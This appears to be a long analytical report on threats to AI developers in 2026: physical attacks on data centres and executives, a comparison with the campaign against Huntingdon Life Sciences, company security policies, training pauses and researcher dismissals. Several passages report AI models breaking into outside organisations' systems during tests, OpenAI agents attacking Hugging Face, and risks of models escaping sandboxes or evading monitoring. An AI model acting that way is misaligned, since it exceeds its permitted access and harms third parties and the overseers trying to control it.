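An attacker without drones can target the power supply. In Mesa, Arizona, police say that a 23-year-old man, Xander McLendon, broke into an electricity substation serving a group of data centres on 21 June 2026 and tried to attach an explosive device to a circuit breaker. He burned himself and called the emergency number. The explosion and fire caused $150,000 of damage, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*. A grand jury has indicted him on charges including arson and burglary, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

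The target suggests that he was interested in the data centres, but prosecutors can prove arson or burglary without showing that he wanted to stop their operation, let alone that he objected to AI. The case shows that someone acting alone can reach equipment outside a data centre's own fences, so a developer that guards its building closely still depends on the utility's security.

In November 2026 Amsterdam police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft data-centre site on suspicion of trespassing. The environmental group Fossielvrij, which opposes running data centres on fossil fuels, had planned a peaceful demonstration. Police confiscated break-in tools from protesters but let them demonstrate. Another group then appears to have joined and broken through the fences, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Police reported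 vandalism and found items apparently stolen from the site. The data centre was still under construction, so damage could delay its opening but not interrupt its operation.

Counts of opposition to data centres can easily blur the difference between protests, such as marches, and attacks, such as breaking down a fence, even though both may serve the same cause. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, found that local opposition disrupted 75 projects worth a combined $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *75 data center projects were disrupted in the first quarter of 2026*. NBC News described this as the most in any three-month period since the group began counting in 2023. The figure covers projects that met grassroots opposition and does not show how many suffered arson or a break-in.

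Opposition at planning meetings and in the streets appears to affect far more construction than sabotage does. Guards and higher fences would do nothing about most of this opposition, and a company that treated its neighbours as a security threat would probably anger more of them. Violence by a few people could also discredit residents who have ordinary complaints about noise, water or electricity prices.

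The danger from that violent minority may be growing. The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, warned that online threats to sabotage data centres could produce a new strand of violent extremism, the Miami Herald reports. Since early 2024, the center's researchers have seen a sharp rise in online calls for physical action against the infrastructure and the people involved in it. They later reported that the threats were beginning to lead to attempts to target people connected with AI and data-centre construction.

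## Case reports: threats and violence against AI staff and offices

The best-known attacks on AI companies' staff and offices have injured nobody, though prosecutors say one attacker meant to kill. Staff are harder to protect than chips, which a developer can keep behind one fence, because employees live at thousands of addresses and travel to work in public.

### The lockdown of November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, WIRED reported that day. An internal message said that a man from Stop AI, a protest group that wants a ban on AI more capable than people, had expressed interest in physically harming staff and had been to the company's offices before. The security team circulated pictures of him and told anyone leaving the building to take off their badge and avoid clothes with the company's logo. The team said it had no sign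 of an active threat, and no attack followed.

Stop AI had already expelled the man. In a public statement, it said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and it disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms". It had told the police and taken steps to notify security at the large AI developers. People inside a protest movement are often the first to notice when a member turns violent, so a developer that treats every critic as an enemy may miss the earliest warnings.

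### The attack of 10 April 2026

*Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Villalobos (2026), gives the fullest account of the most serious case. It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses owned by the chief executive of an AI company, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

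The complaint does not name the victim or the company, but Sam Altman and OpenAI both confirmed that they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

In the document, Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to lead by example if he was going to urge others to kill. He also discussed human extinction and listed names and addresses, apparently of AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The same day, he seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college. If that version included the list, other people received it despite his arrest, and everyone named on it has a reason to review their home security.

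He faces state and federal prosecutions. California's charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at Altman's home, and carry from 19 years to life in prison, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The federal statute's definition of "firearm" includes incendiary devices.

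The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that the suspect brought a gun, ammunition, a knife and a list of targets from Texas. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper reportedly found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). To find out whether he had help, police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, though the call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

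The US Attorney said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Some news reports left out this condition.

The defence describes a much less serious crime, committed by a man who was mentally ill. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. By July, Ward was saying that the defendant had been acutely psychotic at the time and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His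 diagnosis qualifies him for diversion, which lets a court suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. Maxwell reported in June that the defence was seeking diversion, but Ward said in July that they were not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

Attempted murder requires an intent to kill. A document stating that intent is strong evidence for the prosecution, although the defendant's lawyers can argue that psychosis affected his ability to form it.

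### Gunfire near the house, and broken windows in Montreal

At about 1:40 a.m. on 12 April, a car stopped near Altman's home, and someone reportedly fired a shot from its window before it sped away. Security cameras recorded the number plate. Police traced the car, arrested two people and seized three guns from the house where they found the suspects. According to Fox News (2026), the charge was negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly and doesn't require a target. OpenAI said the incident had no connection to Altman.

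ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) cites police as saying that shots hit the house. This doesn't contradict the charge, because a bullet can hit a house that nobody aimed at. The incident shouldn't be counted as an attack on an AI executive unless better evidence of a motive appears.

The motive was much clearer in Montreal in September 2026, when about ten people smashed the windows of a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute, and sprayed graffiti on its walls. One slogan read "burn the data centers". The group also vandalised a nearby building used by an AI company, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Police mentioned only windows and walls in their statement, although "ransack" in the headline suggests that the group searched or wrecked the inside.

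Mila is an unexpected target for people afraid of AI, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the technology's dangers. An organisation's views on safety may therefore do little to protect its staff.

### How common are threats?

Court files and police statements describe a handful of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reports that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton-based group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year of threats against local officials related to AI policy or data centres. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. He said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Police gave no details of a suspect or a motive.

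Companies that sell threat monitoring or bodyguard services often publish much larger figures, such as counts of hostile posts or percentage rises in threats. These figures need more scepticism because a vendor has a commercial reason to count both a post wishing a chief executive dead and a plan to visit his house, which are very different. The figures are useful only if the vendor also explains what it counted and how many cases it considered serious enough to report to the police.

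Security spending is easier to document, at least for listed companies. Meta reported spending more than $20 million in 2024 on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. That is evidence of what one board was willing to pay, but it is of little use for estimating how likely an attack on an ordinary engineer is.

### Guards, anonymity and carrying on

Guards were OpenAI's most effective protection on 10 April. They stopped Moreno-Gama at the headquarters and confronted him until the police came. The guard on duty at the house is one of the two people he is accused of trying to kill, so a company that hires guards also has to protect them.

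The threat of punishment probably did little to deter this attacker. If the allegations are right, he put his name to a document admitting an attempted murder, then carried it to the victim's office, where he could expect to meet guards. Physical barriers such as locked doors still work against attackers who don't fear prison.

The complaint calls Altman "Victim-1" and the police statement about the gunfire didn't name him, but leaving out his name worked poorly because newspapers had already published photographs of his house. Hours after the firebombing, Altman himself published a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. The photo might influence someone who is angry at a public figure and has forgotten that he has a family, but it is less likely to influence someone in a psychotic crisis.

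Anonymity could help ordinary engineers more, because most strangers don't yet know who they are. Removing a badge at the door takes almost no effort, but taking names off papers and staff off conference programmes would do more harm. Researchers build their careers on being known for their work, and outsiders would lose some of the few people who can explain that work to them.

After the attack, OpenAI publicly thanked the police and rejected violence against anyone at any AI lab. The company easily carried on with its work because the attack had damaged nothing it needed for training. The episode doesn't show what a developer would do if its best researchers were afraid to come to work.

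### Were the critics to blame?

Within days, supporters of the industry blamed people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the "doomers" needed "to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Others replied that AI executives, including Altman, had also said the technology could be catastrophic. San Francisco's district attorney criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI in general. Altman called fear about AI "justified" but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

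Groups that want to slow or stop AI development condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, said Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. The group said none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

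Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He called the attack "horrifying" and rejected blaming the AI safety community, but he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He wants continuing work to prevent radicalisation.

Covarrubias's position seems the most reasonable. The document shows that ideas about extinction shaped how Moreno-Gama explained himself, but a great many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and his lawyer attributes what he did to psychosis. Even if the warnings were proven to have influenced him, whether people should stop giving them would depend largely on whether they are true. Groups can fairly be held responsible for more specific things, such as publishing home addresses, excusing violence, or ignoring a member who starts talking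 about weapons. When a Stop AI member did so in 2025, the group did not ignore it.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Activists who target AI developers are better compared with the people who tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences than with the states that have killed nuclear scientists to slow weapons programmes. Huntingdon was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television documentary showed its staff mistreating beagles, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC).

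SHAC's main innovation was to put pressure on everyone who did business with the company, including its customers, banks, insurers and shareholders. Much of the pressure was letters and lawful demonstrations, but activists also published home addresses, damaged cars, sent hoax bombs and falsely told neighbours that their targets were paedophiles. In February 2001 masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, with clubs outside his home.

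Huntingdon's suppliers gave in much sooner than the company did. The Royal Bank of Scotland withdrew its lending in 2001. Stephens, an American investment bank, rescued the company but later withdrew too. After commercial banks and insurers refused to serve Huntingdon, the British government arranged for it to bank with the Bank of England and provided insurance. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day trading was due to begin. Huntingdon needed these relationships to survive, but each supplier stood to lose only one small customer, so it made sense for activists to put pressure on the suppliers.

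Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, partly because security had made it too expensive. Oxford lost its building contractor the same year, but it obtained a court order restricting protests, resumed work in 2005 with builders whose identities it concealed, and opened its laboratory in 2008. In 2006 Pro-Test, a group started by a teenager, organised marches in Oxford supporting animal research, which made it easier for scientists to defend their work in public.

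The British Parliament made it a crime in 2005 to threaten or commit certain unlawful acts against suppliers in order to harm an animal-research organisation. The US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, which also protects people and businesses connected to such organisations. In 2009 a British court jailed seven SHAC activists for between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail, an older offence. Attacks in Britain had fallen sharply by then, but it is hard to say how much the new laws contributed, because police had also put far more effort into stopping them and had arrested the leaders. Huntingdon survived, and SHAC closed in 2014.

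The evidence on scientists concerns self-censorship more than departures. In a 2011 *Nature* poll of nearly 1,000 biomedical scientists, almost a quarter said activism had harmed them or someone they knew, and more than 70% said the polarised debate made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion. Kempner, Perlis and Merz interviewed 41 researchers from several fields for *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), and some said they avoided working on certain animals for fear of activists.

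Some scientists did quit, including Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave up primate research in 2006 after activists harassed his family and someone left a firebomb meant for a colleague. Polls of working scientists miss most of those who quit, so they can't show how many did.

Like SHAC's lists, the list that police found on Moreno-Gama gave people's names and addresses. It included investors as well as executives. Like Huntingdon, AI developers also rely on other companies, including builders, local utilities and insurers, some of which could decide that a data-centre contract isn't worth the trouble. Huntingdon's experience suggests that a developer should help protect its smaller suppliers before anyone threatens them.

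A similar campaign would put much less financial pressure on AI developers. Huntingdon nearly failed over a loan of little more than £20 million, while the largest AI developers raise billions, and their main chip suppliers and cloud providers have too much at stake to leave over minor vandalism. SHAC was also an organisation that chose targets and kept up the pressure for years. On the public evidence, no comparable campaign was behind the firebombing, and the established groups condemned it. Laws against organised intimidation would do little to stop a disturbed person acting alone.

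The risk that staff will talk less in public probably carries over best to AI developers, because attackers can cause it without a long campaign or much money. One attack on a chief executive's house could persuade hundreds of engineers to stop mentioning where they work.

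## Company documents and staff accounts: what developers changed and what it cost

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both moved engineers from product work to security and paused some training. The companies' documents describe these decisions in the most detail, although each company chose what to publish. Staff accounts fill some gaps, but many come from people who were anonymous or had just lost their jobs.

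### Which attackers the companies promise to stop

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic meant the security measures to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as states using attack methods that weren't already known. In a footnote to that month's version of its policy, it also excluded insiders compromised by a state.

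ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which is supposed to withstand insiders. Both criminal cases described earlier involved insiders, though it isn't clear that they were sophisticated.

At that time Anthropic was still publicly committed, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the two lists.

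Anthropic's security recommendations for all developers differ a great deal from its own commitments. It recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, which should thwart most standard operations by leading states, for any developer with a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. For itself, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends roughly SL4 for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Its own plan for those models includes experimental security projects and detailed records of all critical development work. AI would search the records for signs of theft or sabotage.

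Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument is reasonable for the overall danger from AI but weaker for theft, because Anthropic can make its own weights harder to steal whatever its rivals do. The public gains less, though, if a thief can take a similar model from someone else. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change also broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

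In its public roadmap, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic says it hopes to be highly protected against "most attackers" who try to steal its weights, but gives no assurance about future ones. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks its models could plausibly automate AI research as soon as early 2027, which would make them much more attractive to thieves. If both dates hold, such models could exist for several months before the improvements are finished.

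OpenAI's main promise is in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy. The company has promised to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level for hacking until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level, Fortune (2026) reported in July. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI writes the standards itself and decides when it has met them.

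OpenAI is vaguer than Anthropic about which attackers it expects to stop. In November 2026 a spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company invests in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A company can spend money on stopping a state without expecting to succeed, so her statement isn't necessarily stronger than Anthropic's policy, even though it names all three groups. Anthropic's exclusions are more useful to customers and officials because they show where the company thinks it could fail.

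Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes its security levels from RAND, including the attackers each level should stop. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger security for more dangerous capabilities, and the strongest for models that could automate AI research. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treats the levels as recommendations for the whole field, because one company's precautions achieve less if others don't match them.

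### Keeping secrets from colleagues

By July 2025 OpenAI had limited employees to projects for which they had specific clearance, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Staff called this "information tenting". For example, people working on the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who had been briefed on it. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls, tightened entry to its data centres, and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection.

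OpenAI said no specific incident prompted the changes. It made them after accusing DeepSeek of distillation, but none of them would prevent distillation. They make more sense as protection against spies and departing employees.

The secrecy was also far from complete. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository and much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, a code-sharing service. OpenAI and one of the five said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI closed off its most secret projects and left most of the rest open. In that case, an outsider who took over one ordinary user account could still learn a lot,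 as happened in 2023 and again in July 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve openness to attract researchers and because people who can see each other's work have more good ideas. DeepSeek was much more restrictive and reportedly required employees to surrender their passports.

American developers rely more on persuading staff to be careful. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint describes training sessions in which OpenAI tells employees about a stranger who befriends a colleague at a San Francisco playground, regularly brings a child along, and turns out to be a spy. OpenAI also warns them about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce them. Staff are supposed to avoid wearing the company's logo outside the office, use privacy screens on public transport, and wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. Employees at Anthropic and Google have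 received similar warnings.

These habits take very little effort and make a casual approach less likely to work. They protect much less against a colleague who is already allowed in the room.

Developers have also recruited former government intelligence and security officials. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board in June 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former CIA deputy director, David Cohen, and a former NSA cybersecurity director, Dave Luber, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Most counter-intelligence jobs at AI and chip companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. Twenty people at the top of that range would cost $10 million a year in salaries, which is little for companies that spend billions on compute. Finding experienced people is harder than paying them. Christopher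 Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said demand exceeds the supply of qualified people, though his firm benefits from that demand.

Security staff also have limited power over their own bosses. Kathy Lavinder, a security recruiter, said they cannot veto what executives do in private.

### Should developers screen foreign-born researchers?

Several Trump administration officials have said that employing Chinese nationals at AI companies is a national-security weakness, and have alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign citizens, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. A developer that excluded Chinese researchers would lose some of its best people, and some of them would probably join its Chinese competitors.

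Nationality is a crude way to look for spies, though the officials are right that a foreign government can put pressure on its citizens, particularly if their families still live there. If a company had 2,000 foreign employees, two of whom were spies, a check that caught both but wrongly flagged 5% of the others would flag about 100 innocent people. A rule about Chinese nationals would not have applied to Alfozan, who is Saudi. It would also miss people who spy for money. Prosecutors said that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a US court sentenced to 42 months in prison for spying for Saudi Arabia, received hundreds of thousands of dollars.

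Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells insider-risk software, said the traditional approach of verifying who someone is and then trusting them can also miss a threat that develops later. He has a product to sell, but Ding's case supports his claim. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first known upload of confidential files. Monitoring what people do with sensitive files would therefore probably catch more than stricter checks at hiring, and it would apply to everyone, but many researchers will dislike being watched so closely.

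### Engineers moved from products to security

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company redirected about 150 product engineers, moved some researchers from training models to security and safeguards, and stopped developing most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older forms of monitoring could not handle.

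Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all unapproved outgoing traffic, so an intruder who reaches the weights there can't simply send them out.

Anthropic does not mention an attack as the reason. Its accidental leaks in March may have added to the urgency.

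Anthropic accepts that its work on monitoring had missed security tests, especially those that outside partners ran. In April one of its models broke into an outside organisation's systems during such a test, and the company did not notice for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic started reviewing its test records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. It says its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins, because a partner had mistakenly left internet access open. That fairly describes how the model got out, but it doesn't explain why the company took so long to notice.

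In August, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve security, one of Reuters' sources said. This was probably the sprint that OpenAI describes on a page about its defences, for which it declared an internal "code red". More than 250 people took part, and the work took precedence over everything except critical business operations.

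The teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. They had begun by gathering existing findings into one list, so OpenAI had probably known about some of these problems and not given anyone time to fix them. AI agents wrote all the patches but were less reliable at first in judging which problems mattered, and 37% of the findings were duplicates. OpenAI also discovered that some fixes engineers had approved had not yet reached every running system, so counting approved patches would have overstated how secure the company was.

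OpenAI announced another sprint in early November, in partnership with Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had said days earlier that it had hacked Anthropic. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) reports that OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses. Higher rewards may attract more honest researchers, but a state can still offer more money for the same flaws.

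### What the companies paused in the summer

OpenAI slowed down in August partly because agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, and partly because of Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Astra had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

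Much of the work both companies paused was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. A model learning to write software this way may run its own code and use the internet, so it can do damage before its release. The table lists the main interruptions at both companies in 2026.

| What stopped | Reason the company gave | How long it lasted |
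|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: most new product features, from April | Exposure growing faster than defences | Until early summer for most teams |
| OpenAI: research runs in which its newest models could execute code or use online tools | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI soon restored limited code execution, then reviewed each type of work |
| OpenAI: RL training on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
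| OpenAI: Astra work below the stricter security requirements, from 7 August | Astra's hacking ability | Until each type of work met them; many had not by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Need for safer training conditions and more evidence of good behaviour | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |

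OpenAI never stopped all development. It continued some Astra training that met the requirements and did smaller-scale work before restarting the largest run. When it restarted that run, it still held back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, as Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported.

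OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the changes but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring OpenAI's models takes extra computing equal to about 20% of what is needed to run them. OpenAI will need that extra computing for as long as the monitoring continues. The pause was temporary, but it delayed Astra's release by some weeks, according to a September report in Fortune (2026).

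Both companies paused over the summer because their own models had attacked other organisations or might soon be able to do serious damage, and neither presented its pauses as a response to being attacked. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Those concerns were mostly about what the model could do to others.

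Protection against theft played a part. OpenAI's stricter requirements for Astra included better protection and encryption of its weights. Many of the other measures guard against both theft and a model's escape. For example, a computing cluster with no route to the internet makes it harder for a model to escape or a thief to copy data out.

Outside security researchers had also broken into OpenAI in July. OpenAI does not list the break-in among its reasons for the pause, though it may have influenced the decision to reassign engineers.

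In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI was still holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepted that its new requirements slow releases.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, Reuters' five sources said. Some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They thought the controls were so lax that a foreign government could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

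Three of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models. They said employees often changed these tools for their own work, and OpenAI didn't always check whether a change had created a vulnerability. Reuters' sources were worried about outsiders getting in, but a vulnerability in a sandbox can also let a model escape. The public record doesn't show whether one of these changes contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

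Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition explains the neglect of security. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. The hardening inequality predicts roughly this for a company with a small lead.

Widmann replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI added that it now regularly reviews its internal tools, and pointed to Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024.

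Five people are a small part of a large company, and employees who complain to a journalist are unlikely to be typical. But OpenAI's reply does not contradict their main points. It says the company "now" conducts regular reviews, so it may well not have conducted them before. In July, Hacktron's researchers also reached the large code repository that had worried the employees. The staff account is therefore fairly convincing about the weaknesses but less so about managers' motives, because outsiders can't tell whether managers ignored the warnings or judged other work more urgent.

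In a 2023 memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that China could infiltrate OpenAI and study its technology. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner told The New York Times that his dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI told the newspaper that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

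Aschenbrenner's warning holds up fairly well, whoever is right about his dismissal. An intruder had already taken details about GPT-4 by the time he gave the memo to board members, and OpenAI later adopted some of the restrictions one would expect if it shared his concern. But nobody has shown publicly that China did what he feared.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

Secrecy rules can also affect the people who check whether a company is safe. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

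Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

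OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It also claimed to have found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not say what it was. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It promised to continue working with outside assessors and said it was finalising contracts with them. The full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

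Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Both could be partly right, since a person whose job is to explain an incident to an investigator may reveal something that company policy forbids, particularly if nobody has written down the limit. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious either way. Someone who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will find it safest to tell outside assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell assessors and letting someone outside management hear appeals. Otherwise, a policy meant to prevent espionage may also keep information from the people investigating OpenAI's accidents.

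### Hardening while development continued

Hardening was the main response in 2026, judged by the number of people moved and the work displaced. Secrecy increased more gradually and was already under way in 2025. The two companies did little to deter attackers by punishment beyond dismissing employees and helping prosecutors, as one would expect of private firms. Both kept developing models, except where a particular kind of training or testing had become too risky.

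The August pause is weak evidence against the prediction that private developers seldom slow down to protect themselves from theft. It lasted only weeks, OpenAI had promised at least part of it, and Anthropic was pausing some training at about the same time. OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to theft. Its agents had already broken into another company, and a second incident could have brought lawsuits or new regulation.

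Anthropic's effort in April is a better test. It began before the July incidents became public, no known law required it, and one reason Anthropic gave was that well-funded attackers would want Mythos. The company gave up most new product features for two months or more while its competitors continued. The inequality implies that a firm thinking only of its lead would have given up less. But Anthropic kept training models, so it may have lost sales without falling far behind in research. It has not published an estimate of how much the effort delayed its next model.

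Anthropic's experiment with an isolated research network may soon give a clearer idea of how much productivity developers would lose under much stronger security. In May the company postponed the experiment so that the people involved could work on more ordinary improvements. It doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and run real work inside it to measure the loss, though without physical security of the same standard. It has not released the results. If the loss is small, developers will have a weaker excuse for staying below SL4.

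## Laws and official rules: who has to protect a private site

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to defend against, while the US government decides for nuclear power plants and defence contractors. Plant owners must be able to defeat an attacker that regulators have described in writing, and the state takes responsibility for defending against any stronger attacker. Defence contractors accept inspections and limits on foreign control in return for classified work. AI developers also have some recent legal duties, but these are much vaguer.

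### The attacker a nuclear plant must be ready for

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires their owners to prepare for an attack it calls the "design basis threat". *Purpose and scope*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes well-trained saboteurs who are willing to die. They carry automatic weapons and explosives, have help from an insider, and may arrive in several groups at different entrances. The owner must also prepare for bombs in vehicles or boats, and for a cyber attack.

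Nuclear power plants only have to guard against sabotage, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers used fuel too large, hot and radioactive to attract a thief. Facilities that hold material usable in nuclear weapons must also be able to stop thieves.

The public rule leaves out the number of attackers and the size of the bomb, which the NRC keeps in documents that only cleared people with a need to know can read. Some members of the public argued that plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001, but the NRC rejected that argument in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), its explanation of the current rule. Each plant owner writes a defence plan, which the NRC reviews, approves and then tests with mock attacks.

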